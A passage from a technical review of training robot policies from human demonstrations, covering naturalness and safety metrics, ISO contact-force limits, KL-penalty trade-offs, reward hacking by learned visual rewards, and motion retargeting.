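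Paired comparisons avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. In *DreamControl*, 40 participants watched videos of two policies side by side and picked the more human-like one. They chose the policy trained with human-like reference movements between 82.5% and 95% of the time, depending on the task. The preferred policy may still look robotic, because the comparison only ranks the two. The other policy was also sometimes very weak. In the jumping task, it stretched its knees but never really jumped.

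In that study, lower jerk matched the raters' judgments on all five tasks, and the Fréchet distance matched them on four. *ECHO-G* found a different pattern. Its 45 participants watched rendered videos of a humanoid gesturing and rated human-likeness, match to the rhythm of speech, and quality of movement. The table gives the average of the three ratings.

| Method | Rating (1–5) | Fréchet distance | Gap in jerk |
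|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures from speech sound and text, made for the robot's body | 3.49 | 2.28 | 9.0 |
| Same, from sound alone or text alone | 3.05 | 2.36–2.44 | 4.5–5.9 |
| Gestures made for a human body, then converted by a network | 2.65 | 4.73 | 8.0 |
| Earlier human-gesture model, then converted | 1.80 | 4.98 | 27.0 |

The ratings put the four methods in the same order as the Fréchet distance, while the gap in jerk would put the second method first. With only four methods, this is weak evidence for the Fréchet distance in general, but it shows that viewers can prefer a method with a worse jerk score, even when asked specifically about quality of movement.

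Automatic scores can also fail to reflect a difference that viewers notice. *PAMoR* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) generated humanoid movements that convey an emotion, such as an excited handshake. Twelve raters gave these movements 4.05 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.40 for a text-driven system that received the emotion as a word and 3.25 for a system that copied the style of an example clip. Yet an automatic test of whether each movement matched its description scored the new method (0.792) and the text-driven system (0.799) almost the same. Pan and colleagues explain that such tests favour the most typical version of an action. The raters were also guessing the emotion in each clip, so some of the higher naturalness score may reflect clearer expression.

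Many studies of human–robot interaction use the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Its five scales measure anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. For perceived safety, people rate how they feel around the robot, for instance how anxious or relaxed they are. People can feel relaxed next to a dangerous machine, so a good score is not evidence that the robot is physically safe.

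*Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025) used three of the scales, leaving out likeability and perceived safety. Ten people watched a robot arm move a game piece with different speeds and pauses. The arm seemed more alive when it withdrew faster after placing the piece, and more intelligent when it paused longer before lifting. Neither effect was significant when the same people watched the movements on video. With six variations and seven questions, two significant results could easily arise by chance. But if live and video ratings do differ, that matters for the other rating studies in this section, which all used videos, animations or simulated robots.

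### Collisions, falls, speed and distance

Collision and fall rates are the share of attempts in which the robot hits something or falls over. They are easy to understand, but a light touch counts the same as a broken wrist. Measuring the rate of rare accidents also takes many attempts. If the arm places the cup 50 times without touching anyone, the true collision rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of attempts, but the results don't show how safe the robot is around people unless the simulation includes a person who moves realistically.

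Engineers also measure limit violations, such as the share of time steps in which a joint exceeds its permitted angle, speed or torque. *ECHO-G* removes training clips that break joint limits or make the robot hit itself. These checks mainly protect the robot, and an arm can pass all of them and still hit a person.

Peak joint speed is more relevant to people's safety, once the engineer converts it into the speed of the part that might hit them. If a robot's shoulder joint turns at 2 radians per second, a hand 0.8 m from the joint moves at 1.6 m/s. If the elbow, 0.4 m from the hand, also turns in the same direction at the same rate, the hand gains another 0.8 m/s. The peak matters more than the average because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm moving twice as fast has four times the energy.

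Minimum distance is the smallest gap between robot and person during an attempt. A gap of 10 cm may be fine if the arm is creeping and dangerous if it is swinging, so some researchers add velocity to the calculation. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied people passing a robot in a hallway. They used the minimal predicted distance, which is how close the two would come if both kept their current velocity:

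MPD = ‖ Δp + τΔv ‖, with τ = max( 0, −Δp·Δv / ‖Δv‖² )

Δp is the robot's position relative to the person, Δv is its relative velocity, and τ is the time until they are closest. Suppose a person walking at 1.11 m/s and a robot moving at 0.33 m/s approach each other in a hallway, 4 m apart along its length and 0.3 m apart sideways. They will be closest in about 2.8 seconds, with 0.3 m between their centres, so they will probably collide unless one moves aside. The prediction fails if the person suddenly turns, which people often do.

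### Contact force and pressure

When a robot touches someone, the harm depends mostly on the force and the area over which it acts. A force of 100 newtons spread over a padded surface of 20 cm² produces a pressure of 5 N/cm². The same force on a 0.5 cm² corner produces 200 N/cm².

The usual safety reference for industrial robots that share a workspace with people is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. It limits the force and pressure a robot may exert on each region of the body to roughly the level where contact begins to hurt.

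| Body region | Force, pressing or trapping (N) | Pressure, pressing or trapping (N/cm²) | Force, brief knock (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 | No higher limit |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 280 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 180–190 | 320 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 220–250 | 440 |

The limits for a brief knock are twice as high as those that apply when the arm pins a body part, such as a hand against a table, because a knocked body part can move away.

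The specification also provides a way to turn a force limit F into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a mass m_H on a spring of stiffness k, which a robot with effective moving mass m_R runs into:

v = F / √(μk), with μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

For the forearm, m_H is 2 kg and k is 40,000 N/m. If the arm with the cup has an effective mass of 6 kg, then μ is 1.5 kg and the highest permitted speed is 320 / √60,000, or about 1.3 m/s. The policy in the Fréchet example, with a mean wrist speed of 0.9 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, would exceed this limit about 9% of the time if its speeds followed a bell curve. But if the demonstrators usually reached at 1.5 m/s, a policy that copied them perfectly would exceed the limit most of the time.

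In 2025, a revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's material on shared workspaces, so the contact limits are now in part 2 of that standard. The limits cover only mechanical contact, not hazards such as scalding from spilled hot coffee. They also assume an industrial setting. Robots that have to balance raise additional problems, which a later section discusses.

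### Effects on bystanders: legible movement in a hallway

A robot can also disrupt people without touching them, for instance by making them stop or swerve. Legible movement reduces this risk by letting an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. It differs from predictable movement, which is what an observer would expect from a robot whose goal they already know. Legible movement maximises P(goal | movement), while predictable movement maximises P(movement | goal).

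Goyal and colleagues asked 45 people to walk back and forth along a hallway 2 m wide while a wheeled robot came towards them. Each person encountered the robot under five versions of its controller. One signalled the robot's destination, three signalled the side on which it would pass, and one signalled nothing. Two of the three that signalled a side also adapted to the person's movement.

The team measured path irregularity, which is the amount of unnecessary turning per metre walked, and found no significant differences among the five versions. Average acceleration was lower with the three versions that signalled a side than with the other two, meaning that people changed speed and direction less abruptly. But acceleration is only a rough guide to safety, because someone who hasn't noticed the robot also walks smoothly until they collide with it.

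The team therefore also measured how long before the closest approach the minimal predicted distance rose above 0.8 m and stayed there. A longer time means the two settled earlier on how to pass each other. The team also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot contributed.

| What the robot signalled | Time settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was emerging from both movements | 1.63 s | 23% |
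| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% |
| A side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

Signalling the destination did not help because everyone could already see that the robot was going to the other end of the hallway. People needed to know whether it would pass on their left or right. Early signalling itself seems to have helped, because the robot that chose a side at random still did better than the last two versions, even though it often broke the local habit of passing on a particular side.

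To measure perceived collision risk, people rated the statement "The robot will bump into me in the future" on a seven-point scale. They rated the risk higher for the random-side robot than for the two that adapted to them, even though they walked about equally smoothly with all three.

People's ratings matched their behaviour less closely when they were distracted. A second group of 45 people listened to a spoken passage and answered questions on a phone as they walked. Their ratings no longer differed significantly between the robots, but encounters still settled earlier with the two adaptive versions (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach) than with the robot that signalled nothing (0.81 seconds). Questionnaires alone would not have shown this benefit.

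Goyal and colleagues programmed the signals into a conventional motion planner and used no human demonstrations. Their robot moved at no more than 0.33 m/s, so the results may not apply to faster robots.

### Why a natural movement can have any safety score

None of the naturalness measures in this section accounts for where a bystander is. If a robot arm exactly reproduces a recorded human reach, its error against the reference is zero and its jerk matches the recording. Over many such reaches, the Fréchet distance is also zero. Raters who see only the movement cannot tell it from a person's. These scores stay the same if a bystander puts a forearm in the arm's path, or if a heavy steel arm replaces a light padded one, although either change makes the movement more dangerous.

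One task in *DreamControl* was punching a target. Raters found the punch more human-like than the alternative 92.5% of the time. That rating doesn't measure safety, because the punch would have looked just as human-like if someone's face had been at the target.

Recent examples suggest that studies of demonstration-guided training rarely measure safety to people, though there seems to be no published count of how often they do. Cheng and colleagues report task success and Fréchet distance, and *DreamControl* reports success, Fréchet distance, jerk and raters' preferences. *ECHO-G* and *PAMoR*, which generate movements for a separate controller to follow, add measures of gesture, emotion and foot contact. None of the four reports a collision rate, distance or contact force involving a person.

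*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies on humanoid safety published since 2021. It found that most concentrate on physical safety, including collision avoidance, compliant bodies and control after falls or hardware faults, and that work on safety standards lags behind the technology.

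## Keeping the policy close to demonstrated actions

A cloned policy already moves roughly as its demonstrators did, so an obvious plan is to improve it with reinforcement learning while keeping it close to their actions. Designers can mix the demonstrations into every training update or penalise the policy for departing from a reference policy, which is usually the clone itself. Either way, they have to decide how strong to make this constraint and how long to keep it. Several recent systems remove it well before training ends.

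### Demonstrations that fade during training

In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a simulated hand with a method they called demonstration-augmented policy gradient (DAPG), which starts with behaviour cloning. The cloned policies usually failed. In the hammer task, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations showed how to hit the nail, but the policy could make little use of that part until it had learned to hold the hammer properly. The team therefore kept using the demonstrations during reinforcement learning.

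Each update follows a gradient g, the direction in which to change the network, and DAPG builds it from two sums:

g = Σ_robot A(s, a) ∇ln π(a|s) + Σ_demo w ∇ln π(a|s)

The term ∇ln π(a|s) is the change that makes action a more likely in state s. The sum over the robot's own attempts weights each action by its advantage A, which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. The sum over the demonstrations gives every recorded action the same weight:

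w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × A_max

Here k is the number of updates so far, and A_max is the largest advantage in the latest batch of attempts. Setting w to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and a very large w gives cloning.

The factor 0.95ᵏ falls to 0.077 by update 50, so if A_max stays the same, the demonstrations have about 8% of their initial weight. By update 100 they have 0.6%. Rajeswaran and colleagues chose this decay because, early on, the demonstrated actions are at least as good as the policy's own, but they would only bias the policy once it performs about as well as the demonstrator. Late in training, almost nothing in the objective favours the demonstrated way of moving, so the policy keeps that style only if changing it would not increase the reward.

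The table shows how many updates the 24-joint simulated hand needed to reach 90% success in each task, with and without the 25 demonstrations. Each update used 200 two-second attempts. The team also converted these attempts into hours of robot time.

| Task | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball to a target | 52 updates (5.8 hours) | 880 updates (98 hours) |
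| Hammering a nail | 55 (6.1) | 448 (50) |
| Opening a door | 42 (4.7) | 146 (16) |
| Turning a pen in the hand | 30 (3.3) | 864 (96) |

The comparison understates the benefit of demonstrations, because the policies without them had a shaped reward with hints about how to do each task, while DAPG was rewarded only for completing the task. With that completion reward and no demonstrations, the hand learned only the pen task, after 2,900 updates. The pen task offers little evidence about human demonstrations, though, because its demonstrations came from a trained policy.

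Without demonstrations, the hand also moved strangely. It held one finger in a "socially unacceptable" position while picking up the ball, gripped the hammer oddly and used its wrist unnaturally to unlatch the door. Rajeswaran and colleagues judged this from video, without independent raters, and noted that such qualities are hard to measure. The policies trained with and without demonstrations also had different rewards, so the shaped reward may have caused some of the odd movement.

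The evidence on robustness is firmer. The team trained policies to move one ball, then changed its size and mass. The policy trained with demonstrations worked on a wider range of balls. When the ball also varied during training, reinforcement learning from scratch failed to learn in a comparable time, while DAPG succeeded and became even more robust. The team also asked whether the movements would be safe on real hardware, but answered in terms of appearance, training time and robustness, not speed or contact force.

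### What a KL penalty permits

The size of a KL penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Let π(b) be the probability that the policy produces behaviour b, such as a careful placement of the cup, and let π₀(b) be the same probability for the reference. The divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(b) ln( π(b) / π₀(b) )

It is zero when the two policies behave identically. Training then maximises

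Σ π(b) r(b) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(b) is the reward for behaviour b and β is the strength of the penalty.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Suppose the policy makes behaviour b slightly more likely. For each unit of added probability, the reward term rises by r(b) and the penalty rises by β[ln(π(b)/π₀(b)) + 1]. At the optimum, moving probability from one behaviour to another cannot help, so r(b) − β ln(π(b)/π₀(b)) must have the same value for every behaviour that the policy uses. Solving for π(b) gives

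π*(b) = π₀(b) e^{r(b)/β} / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is thus the reference policy with each behaviour multiplied by the exponential of its reward over the penalty strength. *VLAW* (2026), a paper on improving a robot policy together with a learned simulator, gives the same formula for single actions, with the advantage in place of the reward. It uses the exponential as a weight in supervised training, so that better actions count for more.

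Suppose the reference policy places the cup carefully in 60% of attempts, shoves it in 2% and fails in 38%. The reward is 1 for a shove, 0 for a failure and 0.8 for a careful placement, which is discounted more because it takes longer. With β = 0.1, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β gives 0.60 × e⁸ = 1,789 for the careful placement, 0.02 × e¹⁰ = 441 for the shove and 0.38 for failure. The shove's share therefore rises from 2% to 441 out of about 2,229, or 20%.

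| Penalty strength β | Careful placement | Shove | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 65% | Almost 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 99.9% | Almost 0% |

No setting in the table gets rid of both failures and shoves. The ratio of shoves to careful placements is (0.02/0.60) × e^{0.2/β}, which is higher than in the reference policy for any finite β. As long as a shove gets more reward than a careful placement, the penalty can limit the increase in this ratio but can't reverse it.

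A behaviour with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, because zero times any exponential is zero. But a policy that draws its joint commands from a bell curve gives every command at least a tiny probability, so dangerous movements are not ruled out. With β = 0.02, a shove that the reference made once in a million attempts would happen in about 4% of attempts.

The penalty also measures how far the policy departs from the reference, not how dangerous its actions are. If demonstrators often swept hot cups over other people's forearms, the policy can do the same without being penalised. It is penalised for using a gentler grip if the demonstrators always gripped the cup too hard.

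Another difficulty arises in situations that no demonstrator visited. For a single joint command drawn from a bell curve, the part of the KL penalty that comes from a difference in the average command is

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where μ is the policy's average command, μ₀ is the reference's, and σ₀ is the reference's spread. A difference of 0.1 radians costs 0.5 if the spread is 0.1 radians, but 50 if the spread is 0.01. Ideally, the reference would have a wide spread in unfamiliar situations, so that the policy could depart cheaply from what is only a guess.

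In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the spread of actions predicted by cloned neural networks was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. If a robot arm drifts to the left of every recorded path, a cloned network used as the reference predicts an action with near certainty despite having no data there, and the KL penalty pulls the policy towards that bad action. This can make training slow and unstable. Setting a minimum spread avoids the numerical problems, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards poor guesses. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. With this reference, KL-penalised training clearly outperformed earlier methods on simulated walking and hand tasks.

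### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

The closed form also predicts which behaviours grow first. Under a strong penalty, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when its reward is above the reference policy's average. In the cup example, that average is 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.50. Careful placements and shoves both have rewards above 0.50, so at first both replace failures. Shoves start to displace careful placements only when the penalty gets weaker. Anyone who watched only the success rate would see steady improvement in the early phase.

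Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *CriticHack* that this happens with learned visual rewards, which score a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. They told a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers. The starting policy came from supervised training, and the reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of the attempt. Five training runs raised the success rate by an average of 10.2 percentage points, but also raised wrong-object failures, in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, by 10.9 points.

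When the team used the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6. RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model, had much the same problem as Robometer. It raised success by 5.9 points but wrong-object failures by 11.6.

The team then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 attempts for each kind of reward.

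| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the real arm, training with Robometer raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 14.2 points compared with training with the simulator's record. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly certain that the rate rose, but not by how much. The policies were also weak to begin with. A policy that already succeeded in nine attempts out of ten would have far fewer failures for training to change.

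Robometer's scores explain the result. The starting policy's attempts averaged 0.32, because most failures made little progress. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, both well above that average, so both became more common. Robometer seems to detect that a drawer is opening, but not whether it is the one named in the instruction. When the team changed the instruction to the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

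Limiting the distance from the starting policy would not have separated good training from bad, because policies trained with Robometer ended at an average KL distance of 2.46 per decision and those trained with the simulator's record ended at 2.33. Luo and colleagues also tracked training from another starting policy, on a different layout of drawers. The last row of the table shows a reward from a success classifier the team trained on correct labels from the simulator.

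| Reward and stage of training | KL distance per decision | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, 10 iterations | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Robometer, 20 iterations | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Robometer, 30 iterations | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Robometer, 40 iterations | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Success classifier, 40 iterations | 2.45 | +15.9 | −1.1 |

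With Robometer, stopping earlier or training more gently would have reduced both effects together. With the classifier, the policy moved further from its starting point but had slightly fewer wrong-object failures, so what the reward encouraged mattered far more than how far the policy moved.

Stronger optimisation can lead to the later phase, where the bad behaviour displaces the good one. In a separate experiment, the team froze the policy and trained only a small selector to choose among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise that the policy turns into movement. In two runs with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose by 46 and 39 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell by 8 and 6.

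Changing the images that Robometer scores worked. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, renders the images again, and has Robometer score the new images. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now appears to have achieved nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, and training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved did not work, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers.

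Re-rendering requires a simulator. It also removes credit only for moving the wrong object, so a robot that shoves the correct cup across the table would keep its full score.

The closed form also lets an engineer test a reward before training. The engineer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes and checks whether the unwanted outcome scores above the attempts it could replace. This check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and not a similar decoy. The check predicted that training would make the robot stack the decoy more often, and the share of attempts that did so rose from 20% to 69%. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In principle it could cover a hazardous behaviour such as the shove, but the starting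 policy has to show that behaviour at least occasionally, and someone has to know to look for it.

### Demonstrations used only as starting points

*ExoStart* guided the policy even more loosely. The exoskeleton recordings only supplied starting states for training, and no term pulled the policy towards the demonstrated actions. The program ran four attempts from each starting state and kept the state only if some attempts succeeded and some failed, because the policy could learn most from those states.

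The resulting policies sometimes took shortcuts and moved the joints very fast. Si and colleagues added extra termination conditions, which are rules for ending an attempt early, but these helped only partly. In the nut-unscrewing task, for example, the policy still learned to use two fingers, although the operator had used three.

Of the two problems, high joint speed is the more important because it makes any collision worse, however human the movement looks. Turning a nut with two fingers instead of three may look odd, but it is not obviously more dangerous.

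Good demonstrations also did not stop the policy from exploiting the simulator. Simulated objects could sink into each other slightly, so when the hand had to insert a light bulb into a socket, the policy learned to pass the bulb through the socket's thin walls. It succeeded in 98% of simulated attempts, but the camera-based copy succeeded in only 2% of real ones.

Si and colleagues describe a trade-off. Forcing the policy to match the demonstrations can hold back learning and complicates the reward and termination rules, but leaving it free typically leads to unwanted behaviour. They hope future methods will constrain the movement without making the policy less able to handle new situations.

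### Recent training of vision-language-action models

Designers of vision-language-action models disagree about whether to keep a KL penalty, which pulls the learned policy towards a reference policy. Many of them use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces the actions in those that score above the group's average. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) lists removing the KL penalty among the changes that made GRPO effective in *SimpleVLA-RL*, the system that learned to push a can. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a training framework, also omits the penalty from its GRPO objective, though it limits each update.

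Other papers keep the penalty. *PAPO-VLA* (2026) uses it to keep the policy close to a fixed reference policy, and *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) sets its initial strength, β, to 0.02 for three different models, one of which starts from the supervised weights that *SimpleVLA-RL* released. This value is not comparable with the last row of the cup table because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, which GRPO changes within each group, and on whether the penalty applies to single actions or whole attempts.

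A third option is to keep the pull towards demonstrated actions for a while and then remove it. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) compared several versions of this approach on simulated tasks with the OpenVLA model. One used a KL penalty towards a cloned policy, and another added a cloning loss on the demonstrations themselves. Both pulls stayed at full strength for the first 100,000 steps, faded to zero by step 300,000 and were absent for the remaining 700,000.

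| Training | Steps | Success in familiar scenes | Success in unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | – | 82% | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, no pull | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, no pull | 2 million | 92% | 77% |
| Same, but starting from the clone | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| With fading cloning loss | 1 million | 91% | 74% |
| With fading KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
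| With constant KL penalty | 1 million | 86% | 75% |

The fading penalty halved the training needed. A constant penalty took more computation and brought no benefit, which gives designers a reason to fade it out early. But Poyarkov and colleagues ran each version only once or twice, so the gap between 93% and 86% may be partly chance. They also reversed the order of the terms in the penalty, writing it as KL(π₀ ‖ π). This form strongly penalises abandoning actions that are likely under the reference policy, but it doesn't rule out actions that the reference policy never takes.

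*VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the imitation term but updates its examples during training. Training begins with ten demonstrations per task. Whenever the robot succeeds at least as fast as the slowest demonstration, the program adds that attempt to the examples the policy imitates. On ten simulated tasks, this method had an average success rate of 93%, compared with 70% for supervised training on the same demonstrations. Standard reinforcement learning without the imitation term averaged 24% because it collapsed on about half of the tasks.

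The pull towards the examples was therefore important for stable training, but those examples were increasingly the robot's own fast successes. On one task, when Wang and colleagues used only the original demonstrations, reinforcement learning brought only a marginal improvement. With the growing collection, the fastest tenth of attempts averaged 42 steps, compared with 67 after supervised training. In the drawer-closing task, the cloned policy went to the handle first, whereas the new policy closed the drawer directly. If a shove is faster than a careful placement, this method would add the shove to its examples and teach the robot to copy it.

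Guidance can also apply to only part of an action. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, used a large vision-language-action model to give occasional advice to a small, fast controller during training. Their penalty depends only on the angle between the suggested movement x and the controller's own movement y:

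1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

If the large model suggests moving 1 cm to the left and the controller moves 5 cm the same way, the penalty is zero. Moroncelli and colleagues ignored step size because the large model works at a lower frequency and its step sizes may not suit the controller. The program uses fewer of the large model's suggestions as the reward improves, and stops using them for good once the improvement passes a threshold. In several tasks, this cut the practice needed by more than half. But reinforcement learning alone determines the size of each movement, and so the speed of the arm.

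These three studies evaluated the pull by how often the robot succeeded and how fast it learned or finished the task. They are good evidence that a temporary pull helps a robot learn, but they don't show how much of the demonstrated style remains after the pull ends. The demonstrations were also often not human. Wang and colleagues recorded theirs from a scripted policy, and the OpenVLA model that Poyarkov and colleagues started from had been trained on demonstrations from a motion planner.

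### Demonstrators limited by their equipment

A policy that stays close to demonstrations also copies the limits of the equipment used to record them. Si and colleagues compared two ways of using the same exoskeleton. In one, the wearer handled real objects directly. In the other, the wearer used it to control a simulated robot hand, with up to ten tries per task.

| Task | Direct handling | Remote control |
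|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 10 of 10, 8 seconds on average | 9 of 10, 48 seconds |
| Unscrewing a nut | 10 of 10, 15 seconds | 4 of 10, 393 seconds |
| Flipping a cube | 10 of 10, 10 seconds | 0 of 10 |

Remote control also changed how people did the task. They found it hard to flip the peg within the robot's hand, so they picked it up and put it down again. A policy trained to stay close to those recordings would learn this workaround, even if the hand could do better. Si and colleagues attribute the advantage of direct handling to the forces the wearer could feel.

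Another solution is to learn the goal from the demonstrations and let the robot find its own way there. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, collected demonstrations with a joystick that moved a robot arm along only one axis at a time. From these, they trained a network f to estimate how close each state is to the goal. A state t steps into a demonstration of length T gets the target value δ^{T−t}, where δ is slightly below 1, so the value rises towards 1 as the goal approaches. The reward for each step is the progress made:

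r = f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ)

This reward doesn't depend on which action the demonstrator took. But f is unreliable in states that no demonstrator visited. Earlier versions of the method gave those states a value near zero, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead look for stretches of the robot's own attempts that begin and end in states where the network's confidence is high, and fill in the values for the states in between.

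On a real WidowX arm, the cloned policy took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, and the new policy took 12. In a simulated maze, the demonstrators could use only a tenth of the robot's maximum acceleration. The new policy exceeded that limit in every action and always reached the goal, while the cloned policy succeeded in 12% of attempts.

These results measure success and speed, not safety. The real arm must have saved some of the time by moving along several axes at once rather than by moving faster, but the study doesn't report how fast the arm moved or how hard it touched things. In the simulated tasks, Li and colleagues restricted the demonstrators because people commonly control fast robots at low speed "for safety and reliability". The method removes such limits to make the robot more efficient.

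A robot's shortcuts can be a problem when demonstrators had a good reason to take the longer route. In a simple grid world, demonstrators went along two edges and the trained policy cut diagonally across the middle. In the cup task, a similar shortcut would be an improvement if demonstrators moved the arm around the edge of the table because the joystick made a straight line difficult, but dangerous if they did so to keep hot coffee away from a person sitting there. The recorded paths could be identical, and rewarding progress alone would encourage the shortcut in both cases.

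## Following a recorded human movement

A robot has fewer ways to take shortcuts if its reward depends on following the demonstrated movement. In motion tracking, the policy earns reward at every step for matching what a person did at the corresponding moment of a recording. The recording doesn't need to contain robot commands, because reinforcement learning finds commands that reproduce the movement. Engineers can therefore use motion capture or video, but they first have to retarget the movement to the robot's body.

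### Converting the movement

Retargeting begins with an estimate of the person's pose in every frame. Motion-capture cameras can locate reflective markers on the body to within millimetres. With ordinary video, a neural network has to infer the pose, which is difficult when one body part hides another or when the distance to a limb is unclear.

The program then matches key points on the two bodies, such as the shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. GMR, a common retargeting tool, multiplies the distance from the pelvis to each key point by a scaling factor. Wang, Liao and colleagues point out in *SPARK* (2026) that the right factor depends on the posture. Suppose a person's shoulder is 50 cm above the pelvis and their arm is 60 cm long, while the robot has the same torso but a 40 cm arm. With the arm raised straight up, the person's hand is 110 cm above the pelvis and the robot's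 is 90 cm, so the factor should be about 0.82. With the arm hanging down, the person's hand is 10 cm below the pelvis and the robot's is 10 cm above it, so no positive factor gives the right height.

*SPARK* avoids this problem by building a model of the person's skeleton, changing its dimensions to match the robot's, and replaying the recorded joint angles on the resized skeleton. The program then solves for the robot's joint angles q in each frame, a calculation called inverse kinematics. In simplified form, it minimises

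Σₖ ‖ pₖ(q) − p̂ₖ ‖² + λ‖ q − q_prev ‖²

where pₖ(q) is the position of the robot's key point k, p̂ₖ is its target, and q_prev is the previous frame's solution. The second term, with weight λ, discourages sudden jumps. The solution also has to respect the limits on each joint's angle and speed. On the Unitree G1, the average distance from the targets was 1.60 cm, compared with 9.37 cm for GMR. This error measures how well the targets fit the robot's body, not how human the movement looks.

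The adapted movement can still be physically impossible. Changing the length of the legs can make a planted foot slide or sink into the floor, and a bulky arm may pass through the robot's torso. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the whole movement so that planted feet stay still, swinging feet stay above the floor, and selected points on the body stay a minimum distance apart.

In the last repair, the program calculates the motor torques and ground forces the movement would require. A foot can push on the floor but can't pull on it, and friction limits its sideways push to the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing it down. With μ = 0.6, a foot carrying 300 newtons can push sideways with at most 180. If the movement needs more than that, the foot would slip, so the program changes the movement until the forces are feasible.

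If engineers skip this step, reinforcement learning has to correct the movement while learning to perform it. When the team trained a G1 to do a side flip without the force repair, progress stalled for roughly 500 training iterations around the point where the robot was upside down; with the repair, the stall was much shorter. These repairs make the movement feasible for the robot, but the collision check covers only the robot's own body, so the converted path of a hand can still pass through the place where someone is sitting.

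### Hands and missing forces

Matching body positions is not enough to pick up a cup, because a fingertip that stops 2 mm short of the cup exerts no force on it. In *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues used a simulated human hand to replay 25,454 motion-capture recordings of single hands moving objects. An attempt succeeded if the object stayed within 3 cm of its recorded path and, for some tasks, if its final rotation was also within a set limit. Only 7.3% of attempts succeeded.

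The team then trained a policy to correct the recorded pose at each step:

command = recorded pose + Δₜ, with Δₜ = γΔₜ₋₁ + s aₜ

Here aₜ is the policy's output, s scales it, and γ makes earlier corrections fade. The program caps Δₜ, so the hand can't stray far from the recording. The policy is rewarded for moving the object along its recorded path and touching it with the right fingers. With these corrections, the average success rate over 14 objects rose to 59.3%, with rates for individual objects ranging from 33.5% for a power drill to 81.1% for one of the cubes.

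The simulator also supplies the contact forces missing from the recordings. These forces work in the simulation, but the demonstrator may have squeezed harder or more gently. When the team added them to another policy's training data, its success rate at holding objects under a small load rose from 34.7% to 46.5%.

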